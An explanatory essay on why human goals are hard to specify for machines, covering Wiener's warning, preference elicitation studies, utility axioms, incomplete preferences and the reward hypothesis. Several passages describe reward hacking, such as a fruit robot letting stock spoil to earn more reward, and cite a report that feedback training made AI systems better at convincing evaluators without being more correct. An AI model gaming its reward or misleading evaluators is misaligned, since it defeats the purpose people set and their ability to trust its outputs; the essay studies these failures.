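# Purposes, preferences and rewards as accounts of what people want, and the difficulty of specifying human goals for machines

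## Why is it hard to tell a machine what we want?

A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs a specification that tells it what to pursue, such as a written instruction, a collection of human judgements or a rule that scores its behaviour. Researchers have written down what people want in several forms. Economists mostly use preferences, which rank outcomes. Engineers who train machines by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning (RL), use rewards, which are numbers for the machine to maximise. A smaller body of work, much of it in robotics, uses purposes, which describe what an action is for. The same wish can lead a machine to do three different things, depending on which form is used to express it.

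A shopkeeper might tell a robot to clear the rotten fruit from the bench. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same instruction as an example of what a user might want from a robot that learns by itself.

A person's preference ranks one option above, below or level with another. A shopkeeper might prefer a bench of sound fruit to an empty bench, and an empty bench to one with mould on it. A utility function assigns numbers to the benches, giving higher numbers to those she prefers. The numbers 10, 4 and 0 would do, and if only the order matters, so would 3, 2 and 1. She can rank all three benches without giving a reason.

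To train the robot, an engineer would more likely write a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number at each step. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of acting over time made up of states (what is on the bench, how warm the shop is), actions (bin an item, lower the awning, wait) and the chances of moving from one state to another after each action. A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state, and the aim of training is to find a policy that earns a high total reward. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is a number below one.

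Suppose the robot gets one point for each rotten item it bins, the shopkeeper restocks every day, and γ is 0.9. Earning *c* points every day then gives a discounted total of *c*/(1 − γ), or 10*c*. If the robot lowers the awning to keep the fruit cool, one item rots each day and the total is 10. If it leaves the fruit in the sun, five items rot each day and the total is 50. The robot therefore earns more reward by letting good fruit spoil.

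A purpose is what an action, plan or machine is for, stated without reference to a particular setting. Here, the purpose is for the bench to hold fruit that customers can safely buy. A goal is a concrete state of affairs that would fulfil the purpose in one setting. In this shop on Monday, the goal is to have two mouldy peaches in the bin and the other peaches where they were. In a shop that sells medlars, which people eat once they have gone soft and brown, the same purpose leads to a different goal. Unlike the reward function, the purpose rules out spoiling the stock, but it leaves the robot with more to work out, starting with what counts as safe.

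People want an end for its own sake and a means for what it leads to. AI researchers also call these terminal and instrumental goals. Clearing the bench is a means, and selling safe fruit may also be a means to keeping customers healthy and the shop open. It is up to the shopkeeper to decide which goals she wants for their own sake, and she may never have thought about it.

### Wiener's warning

The best-known early statement of the problem comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had long been interested in the subject. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) had defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a goal. By the time he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), checkers programs could learn from their own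 games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, beat the people who had programmed them.

Wiener reasoned that when two agencies foreign to each other work together without fully communicating the purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. People normally deal with this by watching and correcting, but a fast machine may finish acting before anyone has the information to intervene. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine had better make sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

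In one of his examples, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns strategy from a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, and it may win on points while the country is destroyed. He also cites W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

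The warning applies only when people can't easily step in to correct the machine. A shopkeeper who stands beside a slow robot can get by with a poor specification, because she can take the good peach out of its gripper. Once she goes home and leaves it running, she depends on what she told it. Her communication with the robot can go wrong in at least four places, and fixing one may not fix the others.

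### People do not fully know what they want

A shopkeeper asked whether a bruised but edible peach counts as rotten may have no answer until she has one in her hand. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that users of AI agents are often in this position, but that designers assume a user has a complete set of preferences and will reveal them if the agent asks enough questions. In one of their examples, a person buying hiking boots cannot say what lug depth (the depth of the tread) she wants if she has never heard of it.

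A distinction borrowed from economics sorts product features by what a buyer needs before she can state a preference. For a *search feature*, such as price, she can state one immediately. For an *experience feature*, she needs to see examples. For a *credence feature*, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation. In a study of 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. Participants who asked for examples could then state a preference 85% of the time, and those who asked for an explanation could do so 75% of the time.

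Saracay and her co-authors then built simulated shoppers who started with few formed preferences. Five leading language models each talked with these shoppers for up to five turns and recommended five items, and the shopper had to pick the right one. No model passed 56% accuracy in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% when it had the full preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them, so poor search does not explain the lower score.

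The simulated shoppers have a target item from the beginning, which makes the test easier than real life. It measures how well an agent elicits a preference that in some sense already exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a person may not yet have a preference to elicit. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) discusses "criteria drift", in which people's standards change as they look at a model's outputs. For example, the shopkeeper may revise her idea of rotten after seeing the first bench the robot clears.

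### They cannot say all that they know

Even if she has made up her mind about everything, she will not think to mention that the robot should wait while a customer is reaching across the bench, or that the medlars are supposed to be brown.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment that comes close to isolating the difficulty of telling a machine what we want. Researchers gave annotators complete instructions to reproduce through a chat interface. The annotators didn't have to work out what they wanted, but they still conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

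A machine can sometimes do what we want even when we leave part of it unsaid. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much such omissions matter in prompts, the written instructions that software developers give to language models. They collected 60 plausible requirements for the three tasks of explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and they checked how often the model met the rest. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

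Models guessed common requirements well, meeting 70.7% of unstated requirements about format. They met only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. The rule about medlars also applies only in particular circumstances. Writing everything down did not fully solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as more requirements were added to the prompts.

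Current systems would probably score higher, since these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and in the main comparison the reasoning model o3-mini guessed more than the smaller Llama model did. But users can't count on a new version of a model to guess what the old one guessed correctly, and this problem seems less likely to fade as models improve. When a developer moved to a new version, accuracy on unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% as accuracy on stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim.

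### Words and numbers do not carry over as meant

The shopkeeper might tell the robot to throw away anything "unlikely" to last until tomorrow. People attach quite different numbers to such words, depending on context, expertise and prior beliefs. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 language models on 11 expressions of probability and compared them with results compiled from 20 studies of human readers. Asking for an explanation along with the number made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. Two robots from different makers could therefore throw away different things when given the same instruction.

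Words of degree can also fail to convey what we want. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could turn phrases like "slightly more time" into a share of working hours. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50%, while "moderately" produced 45%. When the instruction included the current share, that number generally affected the answer far more than the word did. When the current share was 75%, all ten words Tabach tried led to 80%. He tested only one model and ranked the words himself without checking the ranking against human readers, so the exact order means little, but the finding that four words produced the same number doesn't depend on his ranking.

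A reward function uses precise numbers, but they imply comparisons that the person who chose them may never have considered. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a total of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected total of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the total for staying parked. On these figures, driving remains the better choice until the chance of a crash reaches one in six. An engineer who chose −50 because it looked like a heavy penalty would presumably not want the car to take that much risk.

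Muslimani and colleagues propose a way to check whether a reward function matches a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of possible courses of events, the engineer works out how the reward function ranks the same pairs, and a coefficient measures the agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, the coefficient is (*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*), where *P* is the number of pairs ranked the same way and *Q* is the number ranked in opposite ways. In a study of 11 RL practitioners, those with access to the coefficient were 41% more likely to pick a reward function that worked well.

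In the fruit bench example, suppose the shopkeeper ranks "keep cool and clear" above "let spoil and clear", and both above "do nothing". The reward function gives these 10, 50 and 0. The two rankings agree on two pairs out of three, for a coefficient of one third. But they disagree about which course is best, so a robot that maximises reward will let the fruit spoil.

### A strong optimiser finds the gaps

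An incomplete specification doesn't always do harm. One point per rotten item works well as a rule if the robot can only pick up an item and drop it in a bin, but it can cause trouble if the robot can also work the awning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the safety of an incomplete specification depends on whether optimising it can select behaviour that violates what people intended. That depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available.

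*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic. It treats whatever an engineer measures as a proxy, or stand-in, for the true goal, and holds that some mismatch between the two is inevitable. The two positions are compatible, since every specification may have gaps even if a given machine can exploit only some of them. A more capable machine can exploit more. Researchers call it reward hacking when a machine uses such a gap to score well but fails at what the specification was meant to achieve.

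*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) passes on a classification of mismatches that fits the bench well:

- **Misweighting:** the reward function measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, for instance by penalising wasted fruit too lightly.
- **Ontological misspecification:** it uses a different property to represent the same idea, such as brown skin for decay, and the medlars go in the bin.
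- **Scope misspecification:** it measures the right property over too small an area. If only the bench counts, the robot can put the mouldy peaches in the crate underneath.

Fixing a faulty rule can create a new problem. If the engineer replaces the original rule with a one-point deduction for every rotten item on the bench at closing time, the robot can get a perfect score by throwing everything away. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends building rewards from the objectives people state when asked, rather than from intermediate behaviours that seem to lead to them. Binning rotten fruit is an intermediate behaviour. The advice brings the engineer closer to the shopkeeper's purpose, but the shopkeeper still has to know that purpose and be able to state it.

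### Stating a goal and getting a machine to adopt it

A correctly stated goal can still fail to become the goal a machine pursues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes *goal misspecification*, in which developers or users give the machine an imperfect proxy for what they intend, from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the machine draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In the report's example of misspecification, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In its example of misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

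The coin agent was still good at getting around, which distinguishes misgeneralisation from an ordinary breakdown. A fruit robot could go wrong in the same way. If the rotten items in training were always at the left end of the bench, it might learn to clear the left end neatly and completely, whatever is there.

The boundary between misspecifying a goal and failing to adopt the specified one is not perfectly sharp, because training examples also help specify the goal. Examples in which the coin never moves fit "go to the coin" and "go to that spot" equally well, so one could argue that the goal was badly specified through the examples. But the two problems have different remedies. The reward already singled out the coin, so rewriting it would have changed nothing, whereas moving the coin during training might have helped. Many researchers call misspecification a failure of *outer alignment*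 and the failure to adopt the specified goal a failure of *inner alignment*. The discussion from here on is about stating goals, which would be difficult even if machines reliably adopted whatever goals people gave them.

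## Can what a person wants be written as a ranking of outcomes?

A ranking is fairly easy to state, because a person only has to compare two outcomes at a time. Economists and decision theorists can turn these comparisons into numbers for a machine to maximise, provided the comparisons are consistent in certain ways. Real people's comparisons often aren't, and even a consistent ranking leaves out the reasons for a person's preferences.

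### From a ranking to a scale

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can represent a person's ranking of a finite list of outcomes if and only if the ranking is *complete* and *transitive*. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means, for example, that if she likes a mango at least as much as a pear, and a pear at least as much as an apple, she likes a mango at least as much as an apple.

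If numbers show only the order of outcomes, their averages can't be used to compare gambles. If one coin toss decides between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is higher than the first.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), following an idea of Frank Ramsey's, used lotteries to fix the distances between the numbers. Suppose a customer prefers a mango to a pear and a pear to an apple, and we assign 0 to the apple and 1 to the mango. We offer her a choice between a pear for sure and a lottery that gives her either a mango or an apple, and adjust the odds until she has no preference. If that happens when the chance of a mango is 70%, the pear gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The end points are arbitrary. On a scale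 from 1 to 5 the pear would get 3.8, which is still seven tenths of the way from apple to mango. Someone who had no preference at 20% would rank the three fruits in the same order but think a pear only slightly better than an apple.

Two customers who both put the pear at 0.7 may differ in how much they care about fruit. One may love mangoes while the other finds them only the least bad option, and neither scale would show the difference.

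The calculation assumes that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness:** she can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** her rankings carry over from one pair to the next, as with the fruit.
- **Continuity:** if the pear lies between the apple and the mango, some lottery over apple and mango is exactly as good as the pear.
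- **Independence:** if she likes the mango at least as much as the pear, she also likes a lottery with a mango in it at least as much as the same lottery with a pear in the mango's place.

A person behaves as if she were maximising expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy all four conditions, and she can do so without thinking in numbers.

Each axiom has its critics. Continuity seems to imply that a person would risk her life for $10 at some odds. People do this when they cross the road to pick up a $10 note, though the implication sounds absurd. Independence is harder to defend as a description of people. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for sure and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between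 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many people choose the sure $2,400 in the first and the 33 tickets in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first answer requires 0.34 × *u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function over amounts of money can fit both.

### Reading the ranking off people's choices

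Asking people to consider endless lotteries is impractical, so economists often treat what a person chooses as what she prefers. This *revealed preference* approach guarantees completeness, because a customer at the counter has to take something. If she shrugs and takes the pear, the approach counts her as preferring pears.

People are also inconsistent from day to day, and a strict reading of their choices would make nonsense of that. AI researchers who estimate preferences from behaviour therefore mostly use a noisy model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the chance of choosing an option *c* rises with the exponential of its expected utility:

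P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)])

The number β measures how reliably a person picks what is better for her. If a mango is worth 1 to her and a pear 0.7, she picks at random when β = 0, takes the mango 57% of the time when β = 1, and takes it 95% of the time when β = 10.

The formula keeps the odds between any two options fixed, whatever other options are available. This is convenient but can give implausible results. If the shop puts out a second, identical pear, the predicted chance that she takes the mango falls from 57% to 40% at β = 1, even though another pear gives her no reason to like mangoes less.

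A more serious objection, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people depart from their best option systematically as well as randomly. People misjudge small probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains and settle for what is good enough. A machine that treats these patterns as noise will attribute to people preferences they don't have. It also can't easily learn the errors along with the preferences. If β and every utility change sign together, the formula gives the same choices, so behaviour alone can't distinguish a person who mostly gets what she wants from one who reliably gets what she hates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which rules out the second possibility. How well machines can infer goals from behaviour also depends partly on whether people have a full ranking to infer.

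### Gaps in the ranking

The mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). The best-known case against it is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced and Chang develops at length in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002).

Someone might have to choose between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher when neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better than it was, but many people would still not consider it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal to begin with, any improvement to one should have made it better than the other. So neither career was better, and they weren't equal either.

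One objection is that the chooser doesn't know which career is better. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. She has tasted both, and nobody has more authority than she does on how they taste to her. A sceptic can accept this and still insist that careers are different, because nobody has that kind of authority on which career is better.

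For such cases Chang has a version that doesn't rely on any particular verdict. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than the philosophical one, and its salary is raised until it is better. If a one-dollar raise can never turn it from worse to better, there must be some salary at which it is neither. The two careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. The argument resembles the puzzle about how many hairs make a man not bald, and its success depends largely on Chang's further argument that it isn't a puzzle of that kind.

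Chang thinks the careers may be "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal. For someone writing a utility function, this poses much the same problem as if the careers couldn't be compared, since one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) points out that the small-improvement argument assumes transitivity. A person could be indifferent between the philosopher's life and both versions of the lawyer's, yet prefer the better-paid version to the other. Their ranking would be complete but intransitive. The argument therefore shows that either completeness or transitivity must be given up, and choosing between them requires a further reason. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) adds that such arguments need not threaten rational choice, even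 where they reveal a gap in the ranking.

### Can an exploiter profit from the gaps?

The usual argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers a mango to a pear, a pear to an apple and an apple to a mango will pay a little for each swap, so after three swaps she has the fruit she started with and less money. Philosophers have tried to show that people with gaps in their rankings can be exploited in a similar way.

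The simplest attempt at exploitation starts with a person who has tea and has no preference between tea and coffee, even if one of them costs a dollar more. She may swap her tea for coffee and then pay a dollar to swap the coffee for tea, which leaves her a dollar poorer than if she had kept the tea. But as Gustafsson (2022) concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments*, nothing forces her to make the second swap, so the exploiter may end up having only traded coffee for tea.

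Gustafsson's improved version makes her up to four offers. Accepting one ends the game, and she can keep her tea for free by refusing them all:

1. Keep the tea and pay $1.
2. Keep the tea and pay $2.
3. Swap the tea for coffee.
4. Swap the tea for coffee and pay $1.

She reasons backwards from offer 4, which she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with coffee minus $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the plain coffee she would get by accepting, so she would accept. That makes offer 2 a choice between tea minus $2 and coffee, and again she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with tea minus $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to tea minus $1, so she accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar.

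The trap depends on what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still open. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects this principle for artificial agents. They could follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already refused. An agent that had refused tea minus $1 would then never accept tea minus $2, so it could safely refuse the first offer and every later one. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it affects only choices where the agent has none.

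Gustafsson replied in the discussion below the post that the refused option is a sunk cost, so once the tea is gone, the agent has no reason to let it rule anything out. He also pointed out that completing one's preferences avoids the trap just as well. Thornley answered that he was predicting what advanced machines would do, and a machine can follow the policy whether or not philosophers think it has a reason to.

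One such policy, accepting only trades the agent strictly prefers, avoids the simple trap but can miss out on gains, as noted in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*. An agent that doesn't prefer coffee to tea would refuse to swap tea for coffee, even if the next offer were to swap the coffee for tea plus a dollar. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, therefore proposes a choice rule that is meant to ensure that an agent with gaps in its preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

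Thornley seems to have the stronger argument about machines, since his policy blocks the trap and a machine needs only a memory to follow it. It is less settled whether gaps in people's preferences are irrational. Many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that she could fill the gaps without contradicting herself. A machine that works for her has another reason to leave the gaps open, because filling them itself may lead it to steer her towards a career or a country based on a preference she never formed.

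### Preferences that depend on the question

Gustafsson doesn't think that completeness requires a person to hold every comparison in her head. It is enough that she has a procedure that would produce a ranking when she needs one, just as a calculator can add without storing every possible sum. But people seem to have several procedures, and which one they use depends on how the question is worded.

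The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. People often chose to play the near-certain bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the near-certain bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and then adjust too little for the odds.

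They found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino in 1973. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments or weak incentives explained the reversals. In 1979 they ran their own experiments with controls for both, and the reversals persisted.

Random slips would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern, so the noisy choice model doesn't explain it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues more generally that preferences shift systematically with how the options are presented, so one can't treat people as having a complete ranking that they report with occasional errors. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) cites a milder reading from Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, who argue that reversals are consistent with rational choice if preferences are incomplete. A person with no settled preference between the bets can choose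 one and price the other higher without contradiction. On either reading, a machine that asked only one of the two questions would record a firm preference that the other question would have reversed.

This is evidence for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that people construct preferences, at least between unfamiliar things. It is much weaker evidence that people construct a preference between a bench of sound fruit and a bench of mould, because nearly everyone would rank those the same way however they were asked.

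### What a ranking leaves out

In his essay *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that economists give each person a single ranking and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what ought to be done and his actual choices. He tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed, although he admits that he would have taken the small one himself. His friend asks why he is complaining, since he got it. An observer who recorded only choices would conclude that the first boy prefers small apples. Sen called it *commitment* when people act on a principle even though it reduces their own welfare, and a single ranking can't distinguish commitment from self-interest.

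A ranking of outcomes can also reflect habit or pressure. A person who can't stop scrolling, for example, appears to want to scroll. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts career before relationships has the same preference ordering whether the cause is her own ambition or her family's expectations.

Their other objection is that rankings leave out reasons. A ranking can show that a person puts honesty above tact, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. When two groups disagree about free speech, one may be thinking of truth-seeking and the other of human dignity, and they could argue about those reasons. Their rankings would show only that their preferences differ, as they might over ice cream flavors.

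A ranking leaves out a person's reasons, which a machine needs in new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept because it expresses only that one thing is better than another, whereas thick concepts such as honesty or health also describe the thing. They propose to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options separately under each concept that matters to her, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. If she is choosing between a democratic country where she would probably be poor and a prosperous one with no political freedom, the second step may produce no answer. The model would record that, along with the two considerations that caused it. This proposed description of how people decide still needs testing against their decisions.

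A defender of rankings can answer both Sen and Edelman by including the reason for a choice in its outcome. "A small apple taken out of politeness" and "a small apple left over by a greedy friend" are then different outcomes, and the boy can prefer the first. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, by insisting on full descriptions of the options. This reply works, but if anything about a choice can count as part of its outcome, some utility function will fit any behaviour. One such function gives a 1 to exactly what the person did and a 0 to everything else, which is useless for predicting what she would want tomorrow.

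Alignment researchers mostly use rankings without discussing any of this. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026), five researchers coded 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

Many papers in the survey's sample were likely to use preferences, because the sample consists of papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works on training models with human feedback or on assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless. Annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was thin or thick. An engineer can also train a model on comparisons because they are easy to collect, without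 believing that human values consist of comparisons. The survey is good evidence that this literature rarely discusses the difference between training on comparisons and holding that belief.

### Can better preferences fill the gap?

Most defenders of preferences mean more by the word than consumer choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it for everything a person might care about, however far in the future. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes building machines that are uncertain about human preferences. He imagines a person watching two films, each showing in full a life she might lead, and saying which life she would rather have. The lives can differ in whether she keeps her promises or whether strangers suffer, so her ranking can reflect more than self-interest. Russell also allows that she may not know her own preferences, just as someone who has never tasted durian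 may not know whether she would like it.

That answers the charge of selfishness, but nobody can actually watch the films. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, a list of comparisons between entire futures would be impossibly long. It would also give little guidance about any choice not on it. Russell's broad sense is best understood as describing what a machine should try to estimate, but it doesn't provide a way to write that down. It also assumes that the person would reach a verdict about every pair of films.

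Formal theory can drop that assumption by representing a person's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. A customer who cares about both taste and shelf life might give a mango 10 for taste and 0 for keeping, an apple 0 and 10, and a pear 4 and 4. No fruit scores higher than another on both, so all three are left unranked.

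The repair also has odd consequences. A coin toss between the mango and the apple averages 5 on both counts, so she should prefer it to the pear, although she prefers neither the mango nor the apple to the pear. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* argues that a preference for a gamble should rest on a preference for at least one of its possible prizes, and proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom once preferences have enough gaps. *The shape of incomplete preferences* finds that deleting completeness from the standard axioms gives a convenient theory only if one also strengthens another axiom. Still, mathematics can represent gaps and competing values. The sets of numbers don't contain reasons, but they do keep the different considerations separate.

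Theorists have proposed a different remedy for addiction, pressure and error, which is to *launder* preferences by replacing what a person now wants with what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Some welfare economists leave out choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction. Others consult her preferences about her preferences, as Sen did when he suggested ranking the rankings. Edelman and colleagues reply that each of these filters relies on a standard from outside the ranking. A ranking can't show how much information is enough, or which conditions distort choices.

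The reply is only partly right. If the shopkeeper reaches for a crate because the label says "fresh", but the fruit inside has gone off, a machine can correct her using only the facts and her own preference for sound fruit. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has also supplied the standard for correcting his own preference. A defender can add that accuracy and consistency are modest standards to bring in, and hardly amount to a theory of the good life.

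But the harder cases need more than that. The woman who puts her career first because her family expects it may also approve of her ambition for that reason, so she could give the same answer if asked what she wants to want. Deciding whether her upbringing distorted her preferences or gave her values of her own requires a judgement about which influences are acceptable, and neither her ranking nor the facts about the world supply it. Giving her full information raises a similar problem if people construct their preferences as they go. Two equally accurate briefings that present the facts in different orders might leave her with different rankings, and someone has to choose which briefing she gets.

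## Can every human goal be written as a reward?

A ranking can compare whole courses of events, but a reward function has to divide their value among single steps, usually based on the current state and action alone. Even so, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number that an agent receives over time. This is his *reward hypothesis*.

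If Sutton is right, every purpose can be written as a reward, even if nobody has done so yet. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) draws a further consequence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he and Sutton are both right, fully solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

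### Tasks that have no reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed as a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learning agent. The designer could state the task by listing acceptable policies, by ranking policies, or by ranking histories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, a ranking of histories can express "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty". For each of these three ways of stating a task, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward.

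In a simple case with the same structure as one of theirs, a robot washes fruit at two benches in turn, each with a left and a right sink. The shopkeeper doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side at both benches and leaves the other side clean. She therefore accepts "always left" and "always right" and rejects the two policies that mix sides.

Suppose some reward makes both of the policies she accepts optimal. Since "always left" is optimal, the robot can't do better than left at either bench, and the same reasoning applies to "always right". Both actions are therefore optimal at both benches. A policy that takes an optimal action everywhere is itself optimal, so left at the first bench and right at the second is optimal too, although she has ruled it out.

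Asking only that the accepted policies beat the others, without being equally good, doesn't help. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the rewards for using the left sink at the first and second bench, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the rewards for using the right. Over one round, the two accepted policies together earn

(*a*₁ + γ*a*₂) + (*b*₁ + γ*b*₂)

and the two mixed policies together earn

(*a*₁ + γ*b*₂) + (*b*₁ + γ*a*₂).

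These sums are equal, so the accepted policies can't both earn more than both mixed ones.

Another of their counterexamples is less troubling. Two policies may differ only in what the robot would do in a state it never reaches, and no reward can distinguish them because the robot never collects any reward there. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a preference between policies depends only on the histories they produce. This assumption seems reasonable for most goals, though someone hiring a night watchman may care what he would do in a fire that never breaks out.

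Tasks that no reward can express also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

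The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. A task can provably have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. The shopkeeper might therefore need a new reward for a second shop, even if she wants the same thing there.

### What a goal must be like to have a reward

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and ask what conditions these preferences must meet. Four of the conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to lotteries over histories. Together they guarantee a utility *u* for every history. An engineer could then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in *u*, but that change might depend on everything that had happened before, so the machine would have to keep a complete record to calculate it.

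They therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take a step *t* and two possible continuations, *A* and *B*. Putting *t* in front of both must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every *A* and *B*. In terms of utility,

*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

For example, if *t* is an hour of sweeping and γ(*t*) is 1, adding that hour before each of two possible afternoons must not change how strongly the shopkeeper prefers one to the other.

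Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward *r* and discount γ give

*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

for every step *t* and history *h*. The discount may vary from step to step, which is more generous than the fixed γ in most reinforcement learning. The theorem also has a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean. So Sutton's hypothesis holds for goals that meet the five conditions and fails for any that don't.

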